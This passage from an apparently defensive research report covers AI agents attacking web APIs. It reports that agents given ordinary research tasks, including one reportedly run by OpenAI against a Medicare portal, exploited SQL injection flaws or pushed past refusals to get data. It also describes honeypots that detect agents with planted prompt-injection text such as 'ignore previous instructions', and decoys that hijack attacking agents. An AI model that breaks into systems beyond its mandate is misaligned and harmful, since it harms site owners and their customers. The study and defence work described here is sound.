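Experiments can provide some of the information missing from the logs, because the researchers know the agent's instructions and can decide what goes wrong. Contra's *Protect Your Website* describes an experiment in which the security company Truffle Security gave agents simple research tasks on clones of corporate websites. When the legitimate way to get the information was broken, the agents found SQL injection flaws and exploited them to finish the task.

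This result supports the idea that an ordinary task and an obstacle are enough to lead an agent to probe a website. It also suggests that the failures at the real websites had more to do with those websites than with the agents, since the clones had a flaw to find. But an agent may behave differently on a copy if it notices that the site is not real, and the result doesn't separate the effect of the broken path from that of any error text the agent saw.

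Irregular, an AI security company, distinguishes two ways an agent inside an organisation can become dangerous. An outsider can hijack it, for instance by planting instructions in something it reads, or the agent can act as the attacker itself. Irregular's March 2026 experiments concern the second danger. Agents in these experiments treated a refusal as an obstacle to get past. This supports persistence over simple misreading as an explanation, because a refusal is a much clearer signal than an empty page.

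A sharper test would give agents the same task on the same broken site, but show only some of them a plain notice forbidding attempts to get around the search. If the agents had merely misunderstood what they were allowed to do, the notice should stop most of the attacks. If agents who saw the notice still attacked at nearly the same rate, the cause would have to be what they had learned to pursue, and a refusal message would do little to protect an API.

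## Recognising and misleading AI attackers

A company whose API receives requests from many kinds of agents has to identify attackers from their requests alone. If it succeeds, it can give an attacker false information instead of a refusal. Researchers have mostly tested both ideas on honeypots, decoy systems that attract and record attackers.

### Palisade's honeypot

The best-known attempt to count AI attackers comes from Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2025) describes a honeypot, or decoy server, that intruders could log in to over SSH, a protocol for typing commands on a remote computer. The honeypot ran at ten internet addresses and used two tests to identify language models among the intruders.

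One test used prompt injection. The server's welcome message, files and command outputs contained planted instructions to do something unrelated to the break-in. An ordinary bot can't interpret such instructions, but a language model may follow them. In trials with GPT-4o, text styled as an important message worked every time on both test agents. The classic demand to ignore previous instructions worked 82% of the time on one agent and 6% on the other.

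A person can also read planted text and respond as an AI agent would, so the other test measured response time. The GPT-4o agents usually responded within 1.7 seconds, while people took several seconds. Most ordinary bots also responded within 1.7 seconds, so speed alone would not have distinguished the AI agents from them.

Palisade reported in January 2025 that the honeypot had recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts and 8 potential agents in about three months. A visitor counted as a potential agent if it obeyed a planted instruction. At least one of the eight may have been a person, since its commands often came more than ten seconds apart.

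Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* dashboard listed 14 potential agents among 16,629,593 interactions by December 2025. Three of the 14 had also passed the speed test. The rate of potential agents fell slightly, from 0.98 per million in the original count to 0.71 per million in the interactions after it.

That is weak evidence that AI attacks became rarer. Newer models are better at ignoring planted instructions, and an agent that ignores them isn't counted. Models that reason for longer are also too slow to pass the speed test. For instance, the JADEPUFFER agent's login repairs were slow enough that it would have counted as human under Palisade's threshold.

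### One correct alert in a thousand

Even a very accurate detector struggles when attackers are this rare. Suppose that exactly eight of the original visitors were agents, and that a detector caught all eight but wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest:

False alarms = 0.001 × (8,130,731 − 8) ≈ 8,130

Share of alerts that are correct = 8 ÷ (8 + 8,130) ≈ 0.1%

An analyst would have to check about a thousand alerts to find one agent. Raising the detection rate can't improve this, because the detector already catches every agent. If the honeypot had missed most of the agents and there were really 800, about 9% of alerts would be correct. With eight agents, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to one in a million for half the alerts to be correct.

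If two signals each wrongly flag 0.1% of visitors, both will wrongly flag the same visitor only one time in a million, provided their errors are independent. On an API they often aren't. A faulty update to Harbour Rooms' app could produce repeated errors and unknown field names at the same time, triggering both signals for thousands of customers.

False alarms also do more harm on a real API than on a honeypot, where nearly every visitor is malicious, because nearly everyone who uses Harbour Rooms' API wants a hotel room. Detecting an AI isn't enough to identify an attacker, since a booking company should expect many agents to be booking rooms for customers. AI-driven web traffic nearly tripled in 2025, and more than 95% of it went to shopping, streaming and media, or travel, according to *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026).

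### Signals in an API's own traffic

An obvious sign of a possible attack is a run of related errors on one endpoint. A broken app also causes runs of errors, but it tends to repeat the same one, while an attacker's errors change as the guesses improve. An attacker can hide the run by sending one request an hour or, as the marimo intruder did, by spreading requests across many addresses. Rate limits for each address have the same weakness. Harbour Rooms could count errors across the whole endpoint instead, but then a dozen errors from an attack might go unnoticed among thousands caused by typing mistakes.

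A stronger sign of an AI attacker is that each request changes in response to the last error. But developers write error messages to help people correct their requests, so a programmer debugging a new client or a legitimate agent repairing its own query will show the same pattern. Generic errors would remove much of the signal, since they give an attacker less to respond to. The signal also disappears if the next request comes from another address and the operator can't connect the two. To help with this, the operator could put a unique reference in each error. If the reference later appeared in a request from another address, the operator could link the two senders, even weeks apart. This wouldn't work if the agent didn't copy the reference.

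A field that no genuine client uses can give an attacker away in a single request, so going slowly or changing address doesn't help the attacker. This signal suits a company that writes both the API and the only app that uses it. It might have exposed the attack on Lilli, in which the agent tampered with field names. It works less well on a public API, where outside developers misspell fields or use ones that the company has retired. It also misses any attacker who leaves the field names alone and puts the injection in a field's value.

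Language models often write explanations as they work, as in JADEPUFFER's heavily commented code. Most API fields hold short values such as a date or a city, which leave no room for explanation, and an operator can tell the model to omit comments. To make room for explanations, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, built decoy services that require some writing. One provided its fake credentials only after the visitor wrote a justification of at least 80 characters.

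The same decoy also used its error messages to get information from attackers. It refused an incomplete opening request with an error that listed the missing fields, including the name of the visitor's AI model. Two seconds later, one agent sent all the missing fields and correctly named its own model. Using such declarations and the agents' writing style, the researchers picked the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time. Agents told to give a false name still wrote in a recognisable style. These clues help a defender identify the model behind an attack, but a customer's agent has a recognisable style too, so style is not evidence of bad intent.

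### Honeypots that imitate an API

Several honeypots now imitate web APIs. *OllamaDrama* (2026) describes older ones, such as ApiPot, that return simple fixed replies, and newer ones, such as Galah and DecoyPot, that use a language model to generate replies. HIVE-AI and the OllamaDrama honeypot imitate the interfaces of AI services.

A summary on daily.dev describes a suspected AI agent that sent a web honeypot 58 requests in 19 minutes. The visitor switched between tools, sent requests in bursts, changed strategy partway through and picked fake credentials out of comments in the page's code. Together these behaviours are stronger evidence of an AI agent than any one of them alone, but nobody has confirmed what the visitor was.

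Laboratory tests avoid that doubt. In *Honeyval*, Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues (2026) had language models imitate 16 web APIs and had hacking agents attack them. The agents sent these honeypots an average of 78.5 requests, compared with 30.7 for simple rule-based ones, which would have given a defender much more to study. The agents were told that they might be facing a honeypot, and they could leave if they concluded that they were. They identified the language-model honeypots in about 24% of sessions and the rule-based ones in the great majority. On average, the attack cost 3.5 times as much to run as the honeypot.

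The imitations' main weakness was that they were slow. They typically took 3 to 14 seconds to reply, depending on the model, and the agents repeatedly gave slow replies as a reason for suspicion. The agents also noticed when a reply contradicted an earlier one. A faster model with stored replies cut the delay to 0.2 seconds, but one agent then recognised the honeypot 79% of the time, perhaps because stored replies don't fit the rest of the conversation.

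### Mantis and "Cloak, Honey, Trap"

Decoys can get around the base-rate problem because no genuine client should need a field or password that exists only as bait, so false alarms ought to be very rare. Harbour Rooms might mention an unused "staff_rate" field where only a prying visitor would find it, or plant a fake key that raises an alarm when anyone tries it. Defenders can also set up what security people call a tarpit, which wastes an agent's effort with deceptive replies such as endless pages of worthless results.

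*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) combines several of these ideas in a system called Mantis. It runs fake services beside the real ones and waits for an agent to break into one. One is a login page that deliberately displays a database error, which an agent is likely to read as a sign of an injection flaw. Once the agent exploits the fake flaw, Mantis sends it hidden instructions. In the passive version, these lead the agent into an endless fake file system. In the active version, they trick the agent into giving the defender control of the attacker's computer.

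The researchers tested three agents, running on GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, against three deliberately easy targets. Without Mantis, the agents succeeded in at least six out of ten runs on every target, and usually in nine or ten. With Mantis, they succeeded in fewer than 3% of runs, and the defence achieved its own goal in about 95%. No agent that entered the endless file system turned back within the 30 rounds allowed per run. The fake login page worked less well than a fake file server, because agents often botched their first injection and some then moved on to the real service.

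Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025) relied mostly on false information in *Cloak, Honey, Trap*. Only one of their 15 techniques needs planted instructions. The others include wrong version numbers, logs falsely showing that every known flaw has been fixed, and files that lead the reader in a circle. They planted ten such items on each of 11 practice machines and attacked them with an agent running on GPT-4o. The agent could break into the easy machines and some of the medium ones when they were undefended, but it never found a way in once the defence was added.

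An attacker who knows about the traps can try to avoid them. When Ayzenshteyn and colleagues described their traps in the agent's instructions, the success rate of individual traps fell from 84% to 1%. But the agent also rejected 94% of harmless data as suspicious, which would make it useless as an attacker, because it couldn't reject everything that might be a trap and still find the real flaw.

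### How newer models respond

All of those results come from models that are now old, and planted instructions work less well on newer ones. Pasquini and colleagues reported in 2026 that they are unreliable against leading models such as Claude Opus 5 and immediately reveal the honeypot as hostile. This is fairly persuasive, since the team includes people who built Mantis and Palisade's honeypot. Similarly, when Vero and colleagues told their honeypots to plant instructions, the attempts often failed, and the detection rate rose from 24% to 50%.

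Suspicion also seems to hinder newer agents less than it hindered GPT-4o. In the *Honeyval* tests, Claude Code exploited 92.5% of real vulnerable applications without a warning about honeypots and 98.8% with one. *Rouxii* (2026) reports that agents with instructions on how to spot honeypots recognised 97% of them, while the same models without the instructions recognised 19%. These were widely used honeypots, so an attacker could prepare for them. A decoy that Harbour Rooms designed for itself should be harder to recognise.

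False information has kept its effect on AI attackers better than planted instructions have. Horizon3.ai, a company that sells automated attack testing, compared 10,962 decisions by 21 AI models with those of 47 human testers. Its *Hacking the Hackers* (2026) concludes that deception still works on AI, but for different reasons than on people.

### Where the trap stands

Three tests from late 2026 suggest that a trap's position matters at least as much as how convincing it is. In *AgentTrap*, Wang, Yu and Sun (2026) put a fake endpoint beside a real one with an SQL injection flaw. A language model ran the fake endpoint and adjusted its replies to the agent's latest attempt.

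Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, had a model read each application's source code in advance, plan decoys and false credentials, and list likely weak points. If a visitor touched a decoy, used a false credential or attacked a listed weak point, a router sent all its later requests to an isolated copy of the application. Because attacking a listed weak point was enough, the defence didn't depend on the attacker preferring the bait. The researchers tested it against attackers including ARTEX, a framework that criminals and spies had used in real intrusions.

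In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) built a small records API with a debugging page that leaked a real key. In an early run, the agent ignored every decoy, took the key and exported the records in six requests. Ghifiardi then replaced the real key with a fake one that would get anyone who used it cut off.

| Defence | Attacker | Successful attacks without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake endpoint beside the flaw | Agents on Claude models | 17 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
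| Fake endpoint beside the flaw | Agents on DeepSeek models | 29 of 30 | 22 of 30 |
| Decoys and rerouting | Claude Opus 4.8 | 26 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Decoys and rerouting | ARTEX on DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 20 of 40 | 0 of 40 (31 valid runs) |
| False key in place of the real one | Small local model | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

A fake endpoint beside a real flaw did little to mislead the agents, especially the Claude models, because an agent that has found a working route has no reason to explore another.

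Rerouting did much better because it works whether or not the attacker believes the decoys. In 14 of the 40 tasks, ARTEX's attacks worked on the copy, where they harmed nothing. The router usually identified ARTEX within about six requests, most often because ARTEX had attacked one of the predicted weak points. CodeWall's agent needed fifteen iterations at Lilli before live data came back, so a similar router might have caught it first.

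The router's task was easy, however, because all the attacker's requests came through one entrance and didn't have to be matched to each other. An attacker who kept changing addresses would look like a new visitor each time. Simply blocking the identified visitors might also have protected the real application just as well, but Roh and colleagues didn't test this.

Ghifiardi did make such a comparison, and it somewhat weakens the case for deception. Removing the leak without adding any bait also cut successful attacks from 20 to 0. The false key added only detection, with the system cutting off the attacker in 19 of 20 sessions. The model was small and the API had only one known weakness, so a stronger attacker might have found another way in. Early detection would then have been more useful.

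Deception may also slow an attacker who never touches a decoy, because an agent that finds a password has to consider whether using it will set off an alarm. OpenAI made this argument at the Black Hat security conference in 2026, according to Tracebit, a company that sells decoys. None of these experiments measured how much this slows an attacker.

### When the wrong visitor takes the bait

Decoys produce few false alarms only if legitimate clients leave them alone, but legitimate AI agents may use them. In one of Ghifiardi's tests, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but still looked at the debugging page, used the "leaked" key instead and was cut off. The agents that reused exposed keys to fetch public FBI statistics behaved similarly. Use of a false key is therefore weaker evidence of an attack than it was when only people and simple programs used APIs, though it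 is still strong evidence. Ghifiardi recommends responses that are narrow and easy to reverse, such as blocking one client for 15 minutes.

Sending a visitor to a fake copy by mistake is harder to put right, because Roh and colleagues' router never moves anyone back. At Harbour Rooms, a guest sent there by mistake could receive a confirmation for a room that nobody had reserved, and find out at the hotel desk. If the site had refused the guest instead, they would at least have known that something was wrong. An automated visitor that followed ordinary links never ended up on the copy in 117 runs, which is encouraging, but it didn't log in, search or upload anything.

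False error messages are a particular problem for developers, who rely on real ones to fix their software. False messages might also provoke attacks that an agent wouldn't otherwise have made. Agents with harmless research tasks have tried SQL injection after ordinary searches failed. If a fake database error led a customer's assistant to do the same, Harbour Rooms would record it as an intruder.

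Instructions planted for AI attackers can also reach legitimate users. When Vero and colleagues told their honeypots to plant instructions only in replies to suspected AI agents, the honeypots also planted them in replies to harmless test requests. The share of functional tests the honeypots passed fell from 84% to 62%. On a live API, customers' software would have received those replies.

The risks are greatest when a defence counterattacks. Pasquini and colleagues kept Mantis's counterattacks inside isolated test systems because of the legal and ethical problems. AgentTrap's fake endpoint requests the agent's API key, and it obtained a key in 9 of 48 runs. If the agent were a customer's assistant, the company would have tricked its customer into handing over a working credential.

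## What the cases share and how to model the attacker

The incidents and tests differ in almost everything a researcher would want to hold constant, including the target, the model and the kind of flaw. Still, they suggest that an agent with a head start can make substantial progress in a few attempts. Whether fifteen attempts is a small number depends on how much each reply revealed, which a defender can estimate with a short formula from cryptography.

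### Seven cases compared

| Case | Who set the goal | What the agent knew | Feedback | Requests or time | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lilli | CodeWall, on a model's suggestion | Public API documentation | Database error text | 15 "iterations", within two hours | Access gained | The attacker's account; McKinsey confirms a vulnerability |
| JADEPUFFER | Unidentified operator | A public flaw and a root password | Output of its own code, failed logins | 31 seconds from failed login to corrected attempt, 42 to success | Databases destroyed | Detailed trace, but the operator's instructions are unknown |
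| Taiwan | Unidentified operator | Public login metadata and documentation | Replies from the login system | 12 waves in four days | 85 accounts compromised | One firm's analysis; the government confirms an attack |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI, in training or evaluation | A guest endpoint | Repeated refusals, then command output | Unknown | Access gained | OpenAI and the portal's owner confirm it, with few details |
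| US Education Department | Probably whoever ran a benchmark | A public website | Unknown | 9 odd inputs in 40 seconds, then one injection attempt | Failed | Archived requests |
| Library and Archives Canada | Unknown; the task was finding records | A public search page | Empty record pages | 13 attack requests out of 899 | Failed | Archived requests |
| AWE on a practice application | Researchers | Built-in procedures for each kind of flaw | Page content, errors and timing | 10–40 attempts | 70% success at blind injection | Controlled test with few trials |

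People set the goal in every case where the goal is known. In the Education Department case, the evidence points to answering a benchmark question. Cable and colleagues found a tag beginning with "oai" in more than 10,000 of the requests, and 99.6% of those were for the combinations of year, measure and state that one benchmark question needed. The tag hints at a link to OpenAI but doesn't prove it, since anyone could add such a tag.

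All the agents that broke into a real system had a head start, such as a password, a guest endpoint or public documentation. The two that failed each had only a public website. These cases don't show that the head start made the difference, because nobody knows whether the two websites had an injection flaw to find.

The evidence is also easier to check for the two failures than for the successes. A public web archive recorded the requests in the failures, so outsiders can inspect them. For the successes, outsiders mostly depend on what an attacker, a victim or a security vendor chose to publish. The JADEPUFFER trace is the best of this published evidence. Securonix, a security company, rates the corrections in the trace as strong evidence of an agent and the code comments as only medium evidence.

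Even the laboratory figures need some care. Jaswal and Baghel say they ran ten trials for each kind of flaw on the practice application but report success rates of 55% and 67%, which ten trials can't produce. The range of 10 to 40 attempts for AWE running on Claude Sonnet 4 is probably about right. GPT-4o needed roughly 20% more attempts and Gemini 2.0 Flash nearly 40% more.

### The minimum number of requests

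In cryptography, a side channel is something an outsider can measure about a computation, such as its running time or power use. In *An information-theoretic model for adaptive side-channel attacks* (2007), Köpf and Basin worked out how much an attacker can learn about a secret key from a series of such measurements. They treat an attack as a tree. Each request sorts the possible keys into groups, and the reply reveals which group contains the real one. An adaptive attacker uses that reply to choose the next request.

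Suppose there are four possible keys, numbered 1 to 4, and the attacker can make three requests. The first separates key 1 from the others, the second separates keys 1 and 2 from keys 3 and 4, and the third separates key 4 from the others. An adaptive attacker starts with the second request and then picks whichever request separates the remaining two keys, so two requests always suffice. An attacker who had to choose every request in advance would need all three, because any two would leave some pair of keys that the attacker couldn't tell apart.

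For an API, the secret is the structure of the hidden query instead of a key. The mathematics still applies because it only involves counting secrets and replies. Köpf and Basin applied the same measure to a security protocol in *Automatically deriving information-theoretic bounds for adaptive side-channel attacks*, the journal version of their work.

Phan, Bang and colleagues, in *Synthesis of Adaptive Side-Channel Attacks*, state the limit for repeated requests: an attacker can't learn more bits than the base-2 logarithm of the number of different reply sequences. One bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. If a single reply has k outcomes that the attacker can tell apart, then:

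Information in one reply ≤ log₂(k) bits

After n replies the attacker can have seen at most kⁿ different sequences. To separate N equally likely structures, each structure has to produce its own sequence, so kⁿ must be at least N. Taking logarithms gives the minimum number of requests:

n ≥ log₂(N) ÷ log₂(k)

At Harbour Rooms, an attacker might consider four ways of quoting the city, 20 numbers of columns and five brands of database. That makes 4 × 20 × 5 = 400 structures, or about 8.6 bits. If the search endpoint only returns "rooms found" or "no rooms", the attacker needs at least nine requests. If the attacker can distinguish four outcomes (rooms, no rooms, an error and a slow reply), each request gives up to two bits and the minimum falls to five.

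The same arithmetic helps to judge CodeWall's claim about Lilli. Fifteen yes-or-no replies can distinguish at most 2¹⁵ = 32,768 structures, about 80 times as many as in the Harbour Rooms example. With four possible outcomes per reply, fifteen requests could distinguish more than a billion. An agent reading error text could therefore quite plausibly have worked out the shape of a query in fifteen requests, though the arithmetic doesn't prove that it did.

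### Why good guesses lower the number

The formula above treats all structures as equally likely, but attackers know that programmers prefer some structures to others. The average number of requests then depends on the entropy H, which measures the attacker's uncertainty before the first request:

H = −Σ p log₂(p)

Here p is the probability of each structure, and the sum covers all of them. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025), which studies leaks from company chatbots, gives the minimum number of requests an attacker needs to learn the whole secret as H ÷ ℓ, where ℓ is the average number of bits each reply leaks.

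If 1,024 possible structures are equally likely, H is 10 bits and the attacker needs ten yes-or-no requests. If one structure is instead common enough to have a 50% chance of being right, and the other 1,023 share the rest equally, H falls to about 6 bits. The attacker tests the common structure first, is right half the time, and otherwise needs up to ten more requests, for an average of six.

Pružinec and Nguyen (2023), in *Hakuin*, measured this effect for blind SQL injection. They collected two million table names and 3.8 million column names from questions on programming forums. They then trained a small statistical model to predict the next character of a name from the characters before it. Repeatedly halving the alphabet takes seven yes-or-no requests per character, but Hakuin needed only 2.19 with the model's predictions.

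Hakuin recovered the table and column names of 20 test databases, 12,388 characters in all, with 27,123 requests. The next best tool sent 162,240, about six times as many. This gap slightly overstates the model's contribution, because the older tools needed about 13 requests per character, while an efficient binary search needs seven. Compared with that search, exploiting programmers' naming habits saved a bit more than two thirds of the requests.

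The test databases came from published example designs, and the researchers removed redundant prefixes from the names, so a real company's schema would probably be harder to predict. But a modern language model contains far more information about software than Hakuin's model, which predicted each character from only the previous four. An agent could need fewer or more requests than Hakuin, depending on how unusual the names are.

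Prior knowledge helps much less with random data. Hakuin needed 5.33 requests per character for surnames and 4.28 for password hashes, which consist of random-looking hexadecimal digits. A random hexadecimal digit carries four bits, so an attacker who learns one bit per request needs at least four requests per digit on average.

### What an echoed query adds

A verbose error makes k very large. An error message with 100 characters of free text, using the 95 characters on an ordinary keyboard, could in principle take 95¹⁰⁰ forms, or about 657 bits. An attacker choosing among 400 structures needs only 8.6 bits. If the message prints the failed query, one reply can reveal the structure, and the formula's minimum drops to a single request.

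Most of those 657 bits are useless to the attacker, because only text the attacker couldn't have predicted carries information. An error that repeats the attacker's own input reveals little beyond the fact that the input reached the database. The useful part is what the server adds to that input, such as a table name, the next word of the query or the position of the mistake. At Lilli, the useful part was probably the database's error text about the field names.

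Defenders can estimate k for their own endpoints by sending varied malformed requests and counting the distinct replies, including those that differ only in status code, length or timing. Pružinec and Nguyen describe earlier techniques that extract several bits per request by exploiting endpoints with more than two possible replies, or by combining different replies with deliberate delays. An endpoint with a generic error message can therefore still leak more than one bit per request if other parts of the reply vary.

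### What a rate limit buys

Suppose Harbour Rooms allows each internet address 60 requests a minute and has reduced every reply to one bit. The time an attack takes is at least:

Time ≥ bits needed ÷ (bits per reply × requests per minute × number of addresses)

| What the attacker wants | Yes-or-no requests | One address | 100 addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits about the query's structure | 40 | 40 seconds | A few seconds at best |
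| A random 256-bit key | 256 | About 4 minutes | About 3 seconds |
| The names in one average Hakuin test database | 1,356 | About 23 minutes | Under a minute |
| One megabyte of arbitrary data | 8,000,000 | About 93 days | About 22 hours |

The rate limit barely slows an attacker who is inferring the schema. It may not even be the bottleneck, because an agent needs time to work out its next request. JADEPUFFER's login repairs came 12 and 19 seconds apart, or three to five steps a minute, so a limit of 60 a minute would not have affected them. An attacker who sent only one request an hour would still collect 40 bits in under two days.

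Bulk extraction takes much longer. At one request per second, eight million requests take about 93 days. Prior knowledge shortens this, but at Hakuin's rate for product descriptions, 3.22 requests per character, a million characters of ordinary text would still take 37 days. An intruder working at this pace sends 86,400 requests a day to one endpoint, which a company of Harbour Rooms' size ought to notice.

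Library and Archives Canada's *Technical strain affecting our search tools* describes how the institution noticed automated bots collecting data, sometimes hundreds of times a minute, when its search tools began to time out. The institution doesn't link those bots to the agents that attempted injection there. The bots' large-scale collection slowed the service for everyone, while the agents' 13 attack requests, spread over two days, would have put no strain on it.

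The 93-day figure assumes that each reply reveals only one bit, though. If each reply instead returns 10,000 bytes of the injected query's results, an attacker can copy a megabyte in 100 requests, which takes less than two minutes at the same rate limit. A rate limit therefore protects an endpoint much more if the endpoint also restricts how much a reply can contain.

It also does little to protect small secrets. A 256-bit key is only 32 bytes, so an attacker who knows where it is stored can read it in about four minutes, and the key may give access to another system that has no such limit. Harbour Rooms could lose its most valuable key long before anyone noticed unusual traffic.

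Cryptographers have run into the same problem. In *Formally Bounding the Side-Channel Leakage in Unknown-Message Attacks*, Backes and Köpf (2008) analysed message blinding, the usual defence against timing attacks on cryptographic hardware. They found that blinding slows the leak of a secret, but that the attacker eventually learns all of it. Slowing a leak therefore helps only if the defender uses the extra time.

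### Spreading requests over many addresses

A per-address limit allows more total requests as an attacker adds addresses, so 100 addresses cut 93 days to about 22 hours and 1,000 cut it to just over two hours. Attackers already have the means to do this, as the marimo intruder showed by sending 12 requests from 11 addresses. Bulk extraction is also easy to split up. Pružinec and Nguyen note that their method can work on many strings at once, since knowing one guest's name doesn't help much in finding the next.

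The early stage is harder to divide because each request depends on the last reply, but it is so short that the attacker hardly needs to divide it.

Agents can also send requests through someone else's address, as Cable and colleagues found at urlquery.net. The Education Department's traffic came through a Portuguese web archive and averaged about 139 requests a minute on 17 June, more than twice Harbour Rooms' limit. A per-address limit might have caught that traffic if the archive used only a few addresses, but it would also have blocked a legitimate archive.

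Harbour Rooms could instead set a limit for the whole endpoint. An attacker couldn't get around it by using more addresses, but it would turn away customers on a busy day, and an attacker could trigger it to shut down the booking service. Limits tied to an account are a reasonable compromise where the endpoint requires a login. They are only as strong as the sign-up process, though, and the Taiwan agents solved the picture puzzles meant to keep out bots.

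### What to assume about the attacker

A defender who puts numbers into the formula also has to decide what kind of attacker to plan for. Phan and colleagues assume one who knows the program's code and makes no measurement errors. They call these assumptions strong and justify them by their goal of calculating the strongest possible attack. A defender has good reason to make similar assumptions.

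It is safest to assume that the attacker has read everything the company publishes, including documentation and the code of its apps. CodeWall's agent found Lilli's API documentation. In the Taiwan case, Tenable reports that the agents followed a web address in the government portal's code to a documentation site, where they found the integration guide for the national login system and downloaded two sample projects. The agents reviewed the sample code but found no confirmed exploits, so the documentation seems to have been more useful for learning the system's layout. Attackers also know default settings. JADEPUFFER tried the default username and password on a storage service and the default signing key on Nacos.

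Attackers can be patient, because an agent loses almost nothing by waiting. JADEPUFFER's operator returned within weeks, and the contact details in the new ransomware matched those from the first attack, according to ManageEngine. Agents probed the UNCTAD API over more than two months. Some agents give up quickly, as the 13 requests in Canada suggest, but an agent doing ordinary research has less reason to persist than a criminal does.

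Cost will rarely deter an attacker. CodeWall's founder put the cost of the Lilli intrusion at $20, and Jaswal and Baghel spent $7.73 on all 104 of their benchmark challenges, or about 14 cents for each one solved. (They report 11 cents, which doesn't match their totals.) Clark points out that an attacker who uses stolen model access pays almost nothing. The repetitive part of blind extraction costs less than the rest of the attack, since a script can do it without calling a model.

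Defenders should also expect agents to work in parallel. According to Tenable, the Taiwan operator's software could coordinate up to eight sub-agents in each wave. Eight agents can examine eight endpoints at once, and only one of them has to find a flaw, although they don't infer a single query eight times faster.

The last assumption is that the attacker has a capable model that no provider can switch off. The Taiwan operator built on two open-source agent projects, Hermes Agent and OpenClaw. The separate operator whom Unit 42 investigated combined Hermes Agent with a DeepSeek model. Tenable thinks shared tools like these explain why unrelated attackers showed very similar abilities. There is less evidence of what the tools achieve without human help, because the confirmed thefts in the Unit 42 case came from manual work. Still, after the Taiwan case, a defence that depends on a model refusing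 to cooperate looks weak.

### Where the model stops

The formula gives the minimum number of requests, and a real attacker may need far more. Bultan (2021), in *Quantitative Information Flow and Side Channels*, uses the example of a password checker that returns only "right" or "wrong". A four-digit code has 10,000 possibilities, so the formula gives a minimum of 14 requests. But each wrong guess rules out just one code, so the attacker may need thousands of guesses. If the checker revealed which digits were right, 40 guesses would be plenty. Blind SQL injection is dangerous partly because the attacker can send queries whose results split the possibilities almost evenly.

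Noise also raises the number of requests an attacker needs. If network delays make one timing answer in ten wrong, each reply carries at most 0.53 bits instead of one, and learning 40 bits takes at least 75 requests on average. An attacker may also choose to learn more slowly to avoid detection, like the one modeled in *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems*, who avoids any request likely to set off an alarm and sends safer ones that reveal less.

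The formula can also overstate how many requests an attacker needs. It gives the number needed to identify a structure reliably, but an attacker only needs an attack that works. If 20 attacks between them cover all 400 structures at Harbour Rooms, five yes-or-no answers could be enough. An attacker can also guess. A guess with a one-in-400 chance of success will probably fail against one company, but someone who tries it on 400 similar companies has about a 63% chance of getting into at least one.

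An endpoint that leaks nothing can still be unsafe. If every failed request gets the same reply after the same delay, k is 1 and log₂(k) is 0, so the attacker learns nothing from any number of failures, but a lucky injection could still delete the bookings table.

The formula also doesn't predict whether an agent will find a flaw, because leaked information helps only if the attacker considers the true explanation and sends a request that would reveal it. A scanner could have sent Lilli a million requests with altered values and learned nothing about the field names. An attacker can also reason well about the wrong possibilities, as the JADEPUFFER agent seems to have done with its escape scripts.

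The chance of a successful attack is roughly a product of three probabilities:

P(success) = P(a flaw exists) × P(the agent tests the right part of the request) × P(it learns enough before it stops or someone stops it)

The second and third probabilities are conditional on the ones before them. Limits on leakage and request rates mainly reduce the third. The defender can only guess at the second, which will probably rise as models improve. If the first is zero, the other two don't matter. A server that never lets input change the structure of a query could print the whole query in every error message and still be safe from SQL injection, although the attacker would learn a lot about its database.

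## Removing the flaw and limiting what errors reveal

Harbour Rooms should first repair its queries, then limit what an intruder could reach through any flaw it has missed, and then improve its error messages. Better error messages can prevent serious leaks, but they don't remove an injection flaw.

### Values and identifiers

OWASP tells developers to stop building queries by joining text with user input. Parameterised queries are a safe replacement for handling values, whether the attacker is a person or an AI agent. Finding every query that still needs this fix is the hard part in an old codebase. Searching the source code works better for this than attacking from outside, which only tests the queries the attacks reach.

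Table and column names need a different repair. Before a database can prepare a query, it has to check whether the tables and columns exist, whether the account may use them and what type of data they hold, so the names can't arrive later with the values. A parameter can go only where a constant could, as Laurenz Albe explained in a 2023 reply on the documentation mailing list for PostgreSQL, a widely used database. PostgreSQL's manual describes the same limit for variables in stored functions, which can supply data values but can't change which tables or columns a command refers to.

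Suppose the Harbour Rooms app lets customers sort their results and sends the server the name of the column to sort by. A careful programmer uses a parameter for the name. The database receives "price" as text and sorts every row by that same word, which leaves the order unchanged. Some databases reject the query instead. The programmer sees that sorting is broken and pastes the name into the SQL, which fixes the sorting but gives the endpoint an injection flaw.

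Amazon's cloud division disclosed a flaw of this kind in July 2026. AWS's *CVE-2026-14471* (2026) concerns an open-source program that connects AI agents to outside tools. The component that controls how long usage measurements are kept inserted a table name from the request directly into its SQL. By sending a crafted name, a logged-in user could run any query on the measurements database, including queries to read stored data, some of it API key material, and to alter or delete records. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14471* (2026), an entry in a Spanish vulnerability database, rates the flaw's severity at 8.6 out of 10. Upgrading was the only remedy.

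The usual fix is a fixed list of allowed names, though AWS doesn't describe its own fix. An older edition of OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* recommends taking table and column names from the program's own code. If a request has to influence the choice, the server should map the request's values to the names it expects. Harbour Rooms could let the app send "cheapest" or "nearest" and keep a short list that matches each word to a column. The customer's word would select an entry, and only text written by Harbour Rooms would enter the query. The server would refuse any word that isn't on the list. The same method would have worked for the field names that Lilli's server copied into its SQL.

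Quoting identifiers and rejecting a list of forbidden inputs are both weaker repairs. Quoting, which many databases support, makes the database read the whole identifier as a name. This prevents the injection, but the caller can still name any column, including one that holds password hashes. A list of forbidden inputs fails as soon as somebody thinks of a harmful input that it omits. AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) identifies such an incomplete list as the cause of a flaw in a tool that connects AI assistants to PostgreSQL databases. An outsider could change data through a supposedly read-only connection by planting crafted SQL in content that a logged-in user later submitted.

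Chandramouli and Butcher also want servers to check each request against the API's specification and reject fields it doesn't mention. This is a useful second barrier for field names but, as they point out, much less useful for values, because a guest's name can satisfy every rule about type and length and still contain an injection.

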